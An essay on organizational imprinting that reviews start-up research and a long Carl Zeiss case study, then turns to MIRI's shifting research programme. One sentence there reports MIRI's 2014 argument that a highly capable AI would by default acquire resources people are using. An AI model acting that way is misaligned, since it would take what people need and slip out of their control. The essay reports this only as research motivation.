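There is some evidence from radio that changing strategy hurts performance. In *The effect of core change on performance*, Greve (1999) studied American stations that changed format between 1984 and 1992. A format, such as country music or news, determines which listeners a station competes for, so it is closer to a business strategy than to an employment model. Stations that changed format lost audience share, as inertia theory predicts. Stations often change format after an unusually bad year, and some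 would have recovered anyway, so Greve accounted for this regression toward the mean. The result may not apply to every start-up, because a country station that switches to rock immediately gives up many of its listeners, while a firm that changes its research plans may have no customers to lose.

Whether an organization built around a research agenda would be harmed by changing it depends largely on why its staff joined. People who joined because they believed in the agenda might see a new one as a broken promise, much as employees of a commitment firm might see time sheets. People who came for interesting problems may not mind, as long as the new problems are interesting too. The turnover study suggests a way to tell which motive was more important. If the agenda was part of what the organization had promised, the longest-serving researchers should be the most likely to leave after it changes.

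## Whether the strategy lasts when the founder stays or leaves

Employees may leave when a firm drops what they joined for, but they seldom decide whether it does. In a start-up, the founder usually decides. The founder is normally the first to hold the belief behind the original strategy, and may also defend the strategy by answering doubts and turning down alternatives. The founder may also be the only person with enough authority to abandon it.

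Each role implies a different effect when the founder leaves. If the strategy lasted because the founder defended it, it should become easier to change. If only the founder could have changed it, it should become harder to change. If the founder's belief has already passed into other people, products or contracts, the departure should make little difference. Three studies of start-ups each seem to support a different one of these outcomes.

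### Businesses that outlasted their managers

Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young firms, have long argued about whether to bet on the "jockey" (the management team) or the "horse" (the business itself). In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) examined which of the two lasts. They followed 50 venture-backed firms through three documents: an early business plan or investors' memo, the prospectus for the stock-market listing, and the annual report about three years after the listing. At the time of the first document, the typical firm was 23 months old and had 22 employees and no revenue. By the last, nearly six years later, it had 432 employees.

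Kaplan and his co-authors counted a firm as having changed its line of business only if it markedly changed its products or services, or began selling to completely different customers. They recorded separately whether a firm had broadened or narrowed its business. In their example, Apple would count as having broadened, because it still sold personal computers to the same customers.

Only one of the 50 firms changed its line of business, moving from a new computing platform to an operating system. Kaplan and his co-authors could follow 32 firms to the annual report, and none of those had changed their line of business. About a third were doing much the same as their business plans described, just over half had added something, and 13 per cent had dropped something.

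The people changed much more.

| Share of firms or managers | Business plan | Listing | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder is chief executive | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| Chief executive is the same person as at the business plan | – | 72% | 44% |
| Other top managers from the business plan still in the top team | – | 54% | 26% |
| A founder is a top manager or a director | 100% | 94% | 69% |

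The second row slightly overstates the turnover, because seven firms had no chief executive at first and their first appointment counts as a new one. The last row is the most informative about founders. By the annual report, about ten of the 32 firms had no founder among their top five managers or on the board, yet all ten were still in their original line of business. A firm can therefore keep its original line of business for at least a few years without a founder in top management or on the board.

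Kaplan and colleagues think that a firm's assets hold it together. The share of firms with patents or specialized physical assets, such as shops, rose from 56 per cent at the business plan to 84 per cent at the annual report, while the share that named their people's expertise as an advantage fell from 46 to 16 per cent. Firms that already had such assets at the business plan were also less likely to have a founder as chief executive later, by about 23 percentage points at the listing (only marginally significant) and 44 points at the annual report. A company keeps its patents on a family of drugs when its chief executive changes, and a successor who wanted to enter an unrelated business would have to start from nothing. In that case the strategy lasts because the firm is equipped for no other business, whatever its managers believe.

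The count of one change among 50 firms depends on generous coding. One firm planned a system for tiny internet payments with its own "incentive currency", but by the time it went public it was selling direct marketing and advertising that rewarded consumers with cash. Kaplan and colleagues coded this as broadening. Another went from wireless data communications to wireless systems for health information, which they coded as narrowing. A stricter reader could count both as changes. Even if there were five changes, the share would be only 10 per cent. The coding also matched an independent directory of technology companies for all 22 firms the directory covered.

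A line of business is also a broad category. By this measure, Shockley's switch from the transistor to the four-layer diode might not have counted as a change, since both were semiconductor devices for makers of electronics. The study shows that successful start-ups stay in their line of business, but a firm can do that and still drop its founder's original strategy.

All 50 firms went public, so the sample leaves out most start-ups that venture capitalists fund. If 300 of 1,000 start-ups changed their line of business, and 10 per cent of those that kept it and 1 per cent of those that changed it went public, 70 of the listed firms would have kept their line of business and three would have changed it. A researcher who looked only at listed firms would find that 4 per cent had changed, when the true figure was 30 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample omits failed firms,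 because data on them are hard to get, but doubt that including them would change their advice to investors. The omission matters more for estimating how often strategies last.

Kaplan and colleagues also checked all 106 non-financial start-ups that went public in the United States in 2004. Eight of these (7.5 per cent) had changed their line of business, typically about seven years before the listing. The researchers searched the main sample's histories in the same way, from each firm's birth to its listing, and found only the one change they already knew about. Public sources could still miss a change that a firm made before outsiders paid attention to it. Kaplan and colleagues cite Amar Bhidé's research on 100 fast-growing companies, many of which adjusted their first idea after starting with little formal planning. So in some firms the business that proved stable may have been a second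 attempt.

They also did not record whether any firm had good reason to change its strategy. Most of the annual reports date from 2001 or later, when the firms had lost investors' enthusiasm after the technology crash. But a fall in share prices gives a company that develops cancer drugs no reason to develop something else.

### Founders who would not change course

A new market gives founders more reasons to reconsider, because nobody yet knows which version of the product will sell. In *Start-up Inertia versus Flexibility*, Zuzul and Tripsas (2020) compared four early entrants in the air taxi market, which offers on-demand short flights in small aircraft. They found that two firms kept experimenting and adapting, while the other two actively reinforced their original concepts even as conditions changed and their performance declined.

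Zuzul and Tripsas trace the difference to how the founders saw themselves. Those who kept their original strategy saw themselves as revolutionaries and rejected changes that could have helped, while those who experimented saw themselves as discoverers. A founder who set out to transform travel has failed by his own standard if he ends up running an ordinary charter service, even a profitable one. Finding that the first guess was wrong is no such failure for a founder who set out to learn what travellers would pay for.

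Two American air taxi firms suggest how differently companies in this market could develop, though their histories don't reveal how the founders saw themselves. DayJet, started in Florida by the software entrepreneur Ed Iacobucci, sold single seats on small jets without a fixed timetable. It began flying in October 2007 and stopped in September 2008, when it could not raise more money during the financial crisis. Linear Air, in Massachusetts, started in 2004 with its own small planes and later became an online marketplace for flights by other operators. The original plans may explain much of the difference. Selling single seats works only with enough planes and enough passengers to fill them, so a firm must commit a great deal of money before it learns whether the plan works. A firm that charters out a few planes can change its plan at little cost.

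The four firms give fairly good grounds for rejecting two of the rival explanations. Their market changed, and the original concept was hardly still working at firms whose performance was falling while two neighbours were trying other things. But the founders were still in charge, and their view of themselves may have kept the concept in place, so the comparison can't show whether the organizations had absorbed their convictions.

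Zuzul and Tripsas also drew their explanation from the four cases, so the same cases can't test it. A founder's identity may be partly a result of whether he changed the plan. A founder who has changed it twice has good reason to describe himself as a discoverer, and one who has told investors and staff for years that he won't change it has good reason to talk about a revolution.

### What happens after a founder dies

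If firms keep old strategies because their founders are stubborn, removing the founders should free the firms to change. Many investors act on this idea when they dismiss a founder. It is difficult to test, because a board may dismiss a founder in order to change the strategy, and a founder may leave a firm that is too weak to try anything new. Haveman and Khaire noted in *The contingent impact of founder succession on organizational failure* that research had not settled even whether founder succession harms or helps organizations. They expected the effect to depend partly on the founder's ideological zeal, and studied it in American magazines founded between 1741 and 1861.

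*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (Kim and Kim, 2024) studied start-ups whose founders had died prematurely, because a death, unlike a dismissal, is unrelated to the board's plans. Choi and colleagues had used the same approach with early employees. Kim and Kim compared each of these start-ups with nearly identical firms in the same region and industry that had lost nobody. The data came from US Census records for 1990 to 2015 and covered 33,000 start-ups, according to *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, a summary by Rice Business, which is part of the university where one of the researchers worked. They counted a start-up as having changed if it moved to a new location or industry.

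Start-ups became less likely to change after a founder died. The effect was stronger when the death came during a recession and weaker when the founder had more experience in the same industry. A simple comparison that included founders who left for any reason also showed less change after a departure. Kim and Kim interpret this to mean that founders can bring together the people and money needed for change, which others in the firm find hard to do.

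Rice Business reports that the chance of a major change falls by about 24 per cent after a start-up loses its founder, while Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*, based on an interview with the other author, puts the fall at about 50 per cent. If 100 of every 1,000 start-ups would normally move or switch industry over some period, then 76 (by the first figure) or 50 (by the second) would do so after losing a founder. Recessions may explain the difference, since Rice Business reports that start-ups without their founder are up to twice as likely to stay stuck in one. Most start-ups stay put anyway (900 of the 1,000 in this example), so the chance of staying put can't literally double. If the effect of losing the founder doubles instead, it rises from 24 to about 48 per cent, close to the Wharton figure.

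Location and industry are rough measures of strategy. Some founders move a firm because they want to live somewhere else, and that reason no longer applies after they die. Official industry codes can miss large changes, because a start-up could replace its whole product and stay in the same category. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the codes because even the most detailed American one put disk conversion and the rental of computer time in the same class.

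A founder's death also damages a firm in ways that have little to do with authority. *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, reports that the death of a founding member reduces revenue by 72 per cent more at firms that sell to other businesses than at firms that sell to consumers, and that the effect on employment is twice as large where the founding team has five or fewer active members. A firm that has just lost customers and staff may lack the resources to change. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Choi and colleagues found that losing a first-year employee also shrinks a start-up for at least ten years, yet Kim and Kim found no evidence that losing people other than founders had a meaningful effect on change.

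*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a Census Bureau working paper that also uses founders' premature deaths, finds that a founder's departure significantly raises employee turnover, especially in older and larger start-ups. The effect is stronger among employees who had worked with the founder longer. These employees are the most likely to share the founder's view of what the firm is for. If shared belief were the main thing keeping start-ups on their original course, they should change more after losing both the founder and these colleagues, but Kim and Kim found that they changed less.

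They accept that founders can resist change, and give the internet radio company Pandora as an example. Spotify showed that listeners wanted to choose their own songs, but for years Pandora's co-founder Tim Westergren would not give up curated radio, because he wanted it to help little-known musicians find an audience. Westergren may have defended the old model for a decade, but Pandora launched its on-demand service in 2017, while he was chief executive. Other people had held that job from 2004 until he took it again in 2016.

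### Defending a strategy and being able to drop it

A rough calculation shows how Kim and Kim's result can be consistent with Zuzul and Tripsas's. Suppose that revolutionary founders accept a good reason to change 10% of the time, discoverers 50%, and managers without a founder 60%. Suppose also that, once they accept it, founders of either type can carry the change through 80% of the time, and the managers only 30%. Then revolutionaries would change their organizations 8% of the time, discoverers 40%, and managers without a founder 18%.

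The chance that the firm changes is then 8 per cent under a revolutionary, 40 per cent under a discoverer and 18 per cent with no founder. Change therefore becomes more than twice as likely when a revolutionary leaves, and less than half as likely when a discoverer does. If the two kinds of founder are equally common, the average chance with a founder is 24 per cent, so a founder's departure cuts the chance by a quarter on average, which is about the fall that Rice Business reports.

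These numbers are invented, and many others would fit as well. But Kim and Kim's average could arise even if half of founders were obstacles to change, as in this example, so it doesn't mean that most founders help their firms change. Their finding about industry experience suggests that real founders are mixed in this way. A founder who has spent twenty years in a trade has probably learned to see every problem as a problem of that trade, so when that founder dies, the firm loses an able leader but also an obstacle to change.

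Kim and Kim's result suggests that a line of business may also outlast its founder because nobody left has the standing to change it. This explanation doesn't fit well with the firms that Kaplan and colleagues followed, where investors owned about half the shares before the listing and non-founder chief executives typically held about 4 per cent. A chief executive with that stake and the investors' backing could have changed the business if it had seemed worthwhile. Those firms more likely kept their line of business because they had patents, products and a continuing market. By contrast, a small company whose founder has died suddenly may have only a surviving partner, an heir who has never worked there, and a bank that lent money to the founder.

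The effect of a founder's departure therefore depends heavily on who takes over and on what terms. Investors who appoint a successor usually want change and give the successor the power to make it. Ewens and Marx found that replacing founders improved a start-up's chances of a good sale or listing. That doesn't contradict Kim and Kim, because a founder's death, unlike the appointment of a successor, leaves a gap in leadership.

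Many founders stay on as directors when someone else is chief executive. Of the 21 firms in Kaplan and colleagues' study that had no founder as chief executive when they went public, 71 per cent still had a founder as a director. A founder on the board can still object to a new strategy but no longer has to answer for the results of the old one. In 2012, Timothy Quigley and Donald Hambrick found that new chief executives in high-technology firms made fewer strategic changes when their predecessors stayed on as chair of the board. Most of those predecessors may not have been founders, but a founder presumably has more reason to defend the old strategy.

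For these reasons, a founder's departure is an imperfect test of imprinting. Successors who keep the old strategy may believe in it, may have assets that suit no other, or may want to drop it but lack the authority. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know whether anyone proposed a change after the founder left, and who rejected it. Business plans and Census records don't contain that information, but board minutes sometimes do.

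## Zeiss from 1846 to 1990

The German optics firm Carl Zeiss has papers dating back to its opening in 1846, so researchers can see what its managers decided long after the founder had gone. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, used them to study how one person's way of working becomes a lasting feature of an organization. On six trips to the archives of Zeiss and its sister firm, the Schott glassworks, he gathered more than 300 documents, including minutes, plans, letters and memoirs.

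The two men who set Zeiss's methods had both died by 1905. Forty years later the firm lost its drawings and split into two, one in a market economy and one under socialism. Both firms used many of the old methods.

### Precision first, calculation later

Carl Zeiss opened his workshop in Jena and soon concentrated on microscopes. He was strict about accuracy from the start. When he sat the examination for his licence, he complained that the questions lacked mathematical precision. His first employee, August Löber, who joined in 1847, was just as exacting and trained the firm's optical workers. According to a 1952 history, Zeiss inspected some microscope stands in about 1885, had the worker carry them to the anvil, and smashed them one after another with a hammer, after which the worker left the firm.

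Zeiss's other ambition, to calculate the lenses for compound microscopes, took much longer. A compound microscope combines several lenses and can reveal much more than a simple microscope, which is little more than a strong magnifying glass. Makers built compound microscopes by trial and error, combining lenses until the image looked good, so no two instruments were quite alike. In 1850 Zeiss asked a local mathematician, F. W. Barfuß, to find a method of calculation, but Barfuß died in 1854 without succeeding. According to *Zeiss Company History* (2019), published by ABDO, the British dispensing opticians' association, competition then forced Zeiss to build compound microscopes in the traditional way from 1857.

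In 1865 he tried again with Ernst Abbe, a young physics lecturer at the University of Jena, who joined the firm in 1866. By 1872 Abbe had a theory of how a microscope forms an image. One of its best-known results gives the smallest distance *d* at which a microscope can still separate two details:

d = λ / (2n sin α)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, *n* is the refractive index of the material between the specimen and the lens, and α is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. For green light of 550 nanometres and an *n* sin α of 1.25, *d* is 220 nanometres, roughly a three-hundredth of the width of a hair. With a theory like this, a designer could work out what a lens had to do before anyone ground it. From 1872 the firm sold only optics designed by calculation.

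The new method brought little advantage at first. Wolfgang Wimmer, the company's historian, describes in *Vom Handwerk zur Wissenschaft* (2026) how some competitors advertised that their microscopes did not depend on the Jena calculations. Abbe later wrote that a good craftsman could still make lenses as good as the calculated ones at the time. Zeiss and Abbe kept to the method anyway. It gave them a clear advantage in the 1880s, when the chemist Otto Schott developed new kinds of glass and Abbe's group used them to design lenses far better than any craftsman's.

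The plan is less certain to have originated with Carl Zeiss than Becker suggests. Several of Becker's statements about Zeiss's early views rest on a speech Abbe gave in 1896 for the firm's fiftieth anniversary. The preface to Abbe's collected speeches, published soon after his death, includes a warning that the ideas he credited to Zeiss in that speech were largely Abbe's own. Zeiss clearly wanted a scientific method, since he hired Barfuß and complained in an 1855 letter about the "relentless rigmarole of trial and error". But the method the firm adopted was Abbe's, and it came 26 years after the founding. Of the two features, only precision dates from the founding.

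Becker therefore treats Abbe's early years as a second sensitive period, and evidence other than the lasting result supports this. Between 1872 and 1889 the firm gave up the craft system, in which each worker built a whole instrument, and grew from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350. Nearly nine in ten of the 1889 employees must have joined during the change, so they had no older way of working at Zeiss to defend.

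### How the methods spread through the firm

Becker calls the two ideas, precise manufacture and scientific design, "blueprints for how to do tasks". They were about the work itself, whereas the founder's model in the Stanford project was about managing employees. In Becker's account, neither Zeiss nor Abbe had a particular plan for how to organize a company, yet their ideas about the work shaped the firm's structure as well as its habits and products. He identifies four mechanisms for this influence: early decisions, teaching, role modelling and formal rules.

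The most important early decision came when the craft system ended and Abbe separated calculating a lens from drawing it, and both from making it. At first he did all the calculations himself, but from 1879 he hired others to help and later grouped them into offices. There were two calculation offices by 1899. In 1919 a new management team, which had to reorganize the firm after the First World War, kept this arrangement and expanded it to three offices. By 1943 there were five. The 1919 decision is the best evidence of imprinting, because the managers were redesigning the firm and could have divided the work differently. Becker counts the offices and the specialist jobs in them as structural imprints.

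Teaching left "behavioural imprints", or lasting habits of work. The best-documented pupil is Max Fischer, who worked beside Abbe for over a decade. For two years, Abbe questioned him about the firm's business for two hours every day. He went through Fischer's letters one by one and criticized them from the recipients' point of view. He stopped abruptly once he was satisfied that Fischer would handle things as Abbe himself would. An account in the archive claims that after Abbe's death, Fischer knew in any new situation what Abbe would have approved of.

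Later managers also copied Abbe without his instruction. He had calculated lenses, reorganized the workshops and run the business at the same time, and Rudolph Straubel, a physicist who sat on the board from 1903 to 1933, did much the same. Straubel explained his involvement in so many parts of the firm by saying "that is Abbe's spirit". Between 1919 and 1940, board members had a part in 27 per cent of the firm's patents. Abbe's example was a structural imprint too, since it fixed how broad a senior manager's job was. But a firm that depends on inventing instruments may need managers who understand them, whoever ran it before.

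The product imprint came from Abbe's choice of what to make. For its first four decades the firm sold only microscopes. In the late 1880s Abbe added photographic lenses, measuring instruments and binoculars, choosing products to which the firm could apply its existing scientific results. His successor, Siegfried Czapski, explained that a new product's expected profit mattered less than the chance it gave to use and extend the firm's science.

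These features also supported one another. A manager who wanted to stop designing by calculation would have had to close the calculation offices, find other work for the physicists, and give up products that only physicists could design. Hannan and colleagues' theory of cascading change predicts that a feature tied to others in this way will be hard to remove. At Zeiss the method, the staff and the products all came from the same idea about the work, whereas in the young Silicon Valley firms the employment model and the business strategy diverged within a few years.

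### A foundation as owner

The fourth mechanism, formal rules, worked through the firm's ownership. Abbe took over the leadership when Carl Zeiss died in 1888. On 19 May 1889 he created a foundation, the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, which has been the firm's sole owner since 1891 (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024). A foundation of this kind has no shareholders. It holds the company for purposes its founder wrote down, and the managers must follow his rules.

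Abbe wanted the foundation to preserve the companies, look after their employees and pay for scientific research out of profits, according to the Carl Zeiss Foundation's *Statute*. He set out the details in a statute of 1896 with 122 paragraphs. For the business, the main rules were these:

- The firm could work only in optics, glass, instruments and related industries where technology and science were closely linked. Paragraph 35 ruled out any other kind of business for good, even as an investment.
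- At least one member of the management board had to be an expert in a science relevant to the firm, and board members had to keep working in their own fields after their appointment.
- Besides making a profit, the firm had to contribute to scientific progress. Under paragraph 42 it was to take on some projects that promised no immediate advantage, simply because science needed them.

The foundation spent part of the profits on research at the University of Jena, and Abbe added 14 articles in 1900 to regulate these payments. The statute also covered the staff's health and pension insurance, working hours, pay and leave, and it created an independent workers' committee to advise the board. Abbe gave every employee a copy.

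Most of the business rules described what the firm was already doing. In his commentary, printed in *Vorträge, Reden und Schriften sozialpolitischen und verwandten Inhalts* (1906), Abbe explained that he wanted formal rules to preserve a practice that had so far gone on without them. When he wrote the rules, he had been designing by calculation for more than twenty years. In *Ernst Abbe's scientific management* (2005), Buenstorf and Murmann treat the statute as a worked-out theory of how to run a science-based firm and find strong parallels with much later theories that explain a company's success by its skills and resources.

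A strategy written into the terms of ownership is harder to change than one that only the founder defends. Investors in the firms that Kaplan and colleagues followed could have supported a chief executive who wanted another business. Zeiss had no shareholders, so a manager who wanted to move into a business such as chemicals could not look for owners who agreed with him. The foundation also protected research that an ordinary owner might have cut. Because Zeiss had no shareholders to satisfy, it could accept lower profits than its competitors could.

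Its managers also seem to have felt bound by more than the law. In 1903, while Abbe was still alive, Czapski told the workers that "we need to fulfil this obligation independently of whether we like it or not". In 1933 the Nazi authorities ordered the firm to put a loyal employee in charge of the foundation and rewrite the statute. The managers formally complained, although the leading local Nazi had threatened them with a concentration camp. They had to accept some changes, which the firm reversed as soon as the regime fell. In 1947, when officials in the Soviet zone first tried to nationalize the firm, employees petitioned to keep the foundation as it was, and the attempt failed.

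Still, an edited version of the statute came into force on 1 January 1906, less than ten years after the original, according to the *Statut der Carl Zeiss-Stiftung zu Jena*. Abbe had fixed the foundation's seat in Jena in one of four opening paragraphs that nobody was ever allowed to alter. But according to the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, the authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated the Jena companies on 1 June 1948, and the foundation then took a new legal seat at Heidenheim in West Germany. So one of the few clauses he had tried to make permanent lasted only about half a century. The foundation's purposes lasted longer, and it still owns the companies, although a 2004 reform made them legally separate joint-stock companies.

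### Two firms after 1945

American troops reached Jena in April 1945. The Allied agreements placed the city in the Soviet zone, so the troops left on 1 July, taking 77 of the firm's most important staff with them. The firm's patent documents and technical drawings disappeared. The 77 built a new plant on an empty site at Oberkochen, near Heidenheim, in what became West Germany. In Jena, other managers rebuilt the old works under Soviet occupation and later under the East German state.

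The western firm mostly copied Jena. As a new company on a new site, it seems to have been in a sensitive period, and the version of the thesis that stresses surroundings implies that it should have taken on features of the late 1940s. But its managers again set up calculation offices, development offices (the new name for drawing offices) and a central measurement department. They made the head of each product department responsible for research, development and sales, as in Jena before the war. When the firm resumed making spectacle lenses, it trained new employees to the strictest standards, although relaxing them would have been easier in the shortages of the time.

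In Jena, too, the new head of development chose calculation and development offices. He also kept jobs broad, so that one person designed an instrument and then made its detailed construction drawings. This evidence is better than most of the evidence on the western firm because it comes from internal documents of 1945 and 1946. Much of the western account relies on a former head of research who wrote in 1983 and may have remembered more continuity than there was.

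The two firms did not copy everything. In March 1946 the Jena managers set up central departments for research and for development, which Abbe had left to the product departments. The western firm also created some central units. Zeiss had been slowly centralizing since 1911, and Becker argues that it did so more slowly than other companies. Changing more slowly than other companies is a weaker kind of persistence than rebuilding an office, and it is harder to measure.

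Zeiss lost its drawings, its site and many of its people in 1945, so that year is a demanding test of whether the firm could carry on with its methods. But it is a poor test of whether the managers would keep the methods once the reasons for them had gone, because the war did not remove those reasons, and laboratories still needed good microscopes. Losing the drawings may even have made calculation more valuable, since a firm that can calculate a lens can replace a lost design without an old pattern to copy.

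### What the patents show

The best-known comparison of the two firms, Kogut and Zander's *Did Socialism Fail to Innovate?* (2000), examines how well a socialist economy could innovate compared with a market economy. Comparing whole countries is difficult because so much else differs, but the two Zeiss firms had been one company until 1945. Kogut and Zander followed the firms' patents from 1950 to 1990.

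Kogut and Zander found that Jena gradually developed considerable technical ability. The two firms' patents were also distributed very similarly across technology classes, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Kogut and Zander used the firms' common origin to isolate the effect of the economic system, but their comparison also bears on imprinting. The firms still resembled each other under very different economic systems, so what they shared before 1945 is a natural explanation. The statute can't be the whole explanation, because the authorities in the Soviet zone suspended it in 1948.

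However, a correlation of 0.93 is less striking than it sounds, because any two optics companies might score highly. If two firms each had 60 per cent of their patents in optics, and the shares in four other fields were 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent for the first and 5, 5, 10 and 20 for the second, their priorities outside optics would be opposite. The correlation over the five fields would still be 0.88, because the large share in optics dominates the calculation. A more informative comparison is with a company that never belonged to Zeiss, such as Leitz, the microscope and camera maker in Wetzlar. If Jena's patents matched Oberkochen's much more closely than they matched Leitz's, the common past would be the likely reason.

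Patents also show only what a firm invented. They can support the claim that Abbe's choice of products lasted, but they provide little evidence of whether the engineers designed by calculation or how strictly the workshops checked their parts. Each firm could read the other's patents, and the two had good reason to watch each other because they sold to some of the same customers and spent years in court over the right to the Zeiss name.

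The East German state eventually pushed Jena away from the common pattern. Kogut and Zander describe political pressure on leading firms to innovate "by plan", and Knowledge at Wharton's *Did Socialism Fail to Innovate?* adds that the plan forced Jena to diversify into areas where it knew it had already failed. In the 1980s, for example, the Jena group took over the country's effort to make advanced memory chips. Jena followed Abbe's rule of choosing products that built on existing results until an owner with other aims had the power to override it.

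### Why the methods may have lasted

Zeiss may have kept designing optics by calculation because it remained the best method. Wimmer writes that after the improvements of the 1880s, competitors that didn't adopt scientific methods eventually failed. If so, a company entering the industry in 1920 would also have designed lenses by calculation, and imprinting isn't needed to explain why Zeiss did. From 1872 to the mid-1880s, the method had little advantage yet, and Carl Zeiss and Ernst Abbe kept it out of conviction. But they were still running the firm, so those years don't show whether the organization would have kept it without them.

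Features that cost the firm money are better evidence of an imprint. Some people mocked Zeiss as a research laboratory with a factory attached. Wimmer, who generally admires the firm, says that its commitment to science sometimes led to weak profits and brought it close to bankruptcy in the 1990s. Reunification was probably another cause, because the western firm had just taken over parts of the Jena company as East German industry was collapsing, which would have strained any business.

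The same commitment later led to a major success. Zeiss spent more than twenty years developing optics for extreme ultraviolet light, which chip makers use to print the most densely packed chips. Well-known Japanese competitors gave up because they no longer believed such optics were possible. Wimmer is sure that Zeiss could not have succeeded without its attachment to research. He may be right, but if the project had failed, historians would probably have blamed the same attachment. The Sprague and Motorola cases present the same difficulty.

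Another possibility is that the people, rather than the organization, carried the methods. The 77 who went west were managers and scientists who had spent years at Jena, so they would naturally have rebuilt what they knew. The people who remained in Jena had the same training. This explanation fits the evidence well, and it is compatible with imprinting, since Abbe had been dead for forty years and his methods must have reached most of these people through others. But it implies that the methods could disappear once those people retired. In the western firm, product heads were responsible for everything from research to sales, in principle, until mid-1966. A manager who was 45 when the Americans moved him would have turned 65 in 1965. That may be a coincidence, and the ages of the 77 would help settle it.

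The most serious limitation of Becker's study is the choice of case. He picked Zeiss partly because earlier writers had described its persistence as extreme, and he then searched the documents for features that had persisted. This is a reasonable way to find out how an imprint forms, and he is open about it. But it can't show how much of the early firm survived, because he wasn't looking for features that disappeared. Some of these appear in his own account, and ZEISS's web page *Ernst Abbe* describes another. Abbe opposed patents on principle until 1890, when he came to think that secrecy would hold back science even more.

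| Early feature | Introduced | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict precision in manufacture | 1846 | Kept by both firms after 1945 |
| Each worker builds a whole instrument | 1846 | Given up between the 1870s and 1889 |
| Only microscopes | 1847 | Given up in the late 1880s |
| No patents on microscope inventions | By the 1870s | Given up in 1890 |
| Design by calculation | 1872 | Kept by both firms after 1945 |
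| Product heads control research, production and sales | Mid-1890s | Weakened in Jena in 1946, kept in the West until 1966 |

Abbe ended three of these six, or helped to end them, while the firm was still growing fast. What he left in place when he retired lasted much longer, perhaps because he had written much of it into the statute. Nobody knows how many other workshop owners of the 1840s were as stubborn about their methods as Carl Zeiss, because few of their firms survived long enough to set up an archive.

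## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its changing research programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to ensure that AI smarter than people has a good effect on the world. It opened in 2000, and one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has been there ever since. In that time MIRI has changed its main activity at least five times, whereas Zeiss kept its main methods for decades after Abbe died.

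The changes are easy to follow because MIRI's staff usually explained them publicly at the time. But they also wrote nearly all of the record, often while asking for donations, so the record may make the changes look more orderly than they were.

### From building AI to making it safe

In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that its founders, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem.

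Older documents suggest that the turn was less abrupt and that Yudkowsky was thinking about safety almost from the start. On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, the organization gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the design features that a benevolent AI would need.

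Yudkowsky's recollections help reconcile the two versions. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that by 2001 he had noticed the problem but did not really believe he could fail. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he described his younger self as meeting each objection by "finding new justifications for just the same plan he pursued before". In late 2002 he looked again at AI designs he had proposed in 1997, concluded they would have been disastrous, and stopped. By his own account he had avoided changing his mind for six years, partly because AI researchers lose standing when they admit they aren't ready to write code.

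This is the clearest case in MIRI's history of a plan outlasting the reasons for it. But Yudkowsky had the plan three years before MIRI existed and gave it up while he was still there, so, like Shockley's diode, it was more a founder's project than the organization's.

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in reducing the risk of human extinction and in reasoning better. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught rationality.

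### A bet on mathematics

In 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and gave up most of this work. It passed the Summit to Singularity University and moved the rationality training into a separate organization. MIRI (2013) explained that it had decided to concentrate on mathematics after three months of planning, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun outreach with more prestige than MIRI could offer, and mathematicians would work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they worried about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

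The director, Luke Muehlhauser, told supporters that the move to technical work had been a goal for roughly a decade (*Greetings from The Executive Director*). If so, MIRI was returning to what it had wanted in 2003. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013) gave different reasons, expecting that nobody else would start this work and that some insights into strategy would come only from doing it.

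One early problem, the Löbian obstacle, illustrates the kind of mathematics. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, it must show that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. It therefore needs

□P → P

for every statement P about safety, where □P means that the axioms prove P. But Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that a system strong enough for arithmetic can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P. The AI can't give its successor general approval. It could approve one with weaker axioms, but each later generation would then be weaker still.

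MIRI called this programme "agent foundations", meaning the theory of how an idealized reasoner should think and decide. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) justified it partly by arguing that a highly capable AI would by default have reason to acquire resources that people are using, since more resources help with nearly any goal. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, added that little was known about how such systems would work, so researchers should begin with basic theory.

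The third premise was that this theory would be useful whatever the systems' design. To find suitable problems, MIRI's researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve if the task were easier, for example if they had unlimited computing power. They kept the problems that mathematicians could already work on, that ordinary AI research would not solve anyway, and that people could not safely leave to a machine. MIRI (2015) admitted that it was controversial to claim this method would find problems whose solutions would make real software safer.

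When MIRI's research agenda appeared, one reader doubted this. He thought that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype would be very useful for thinking about safety.

### How the mathematics went

Nate Soares, who became executive director in 2015, predicted each year's progress and later scored it. The scores run from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress) and come from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

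| Research area | 2015 predicted | 2015 result | 2016 predicted | 2016 result | 2017 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
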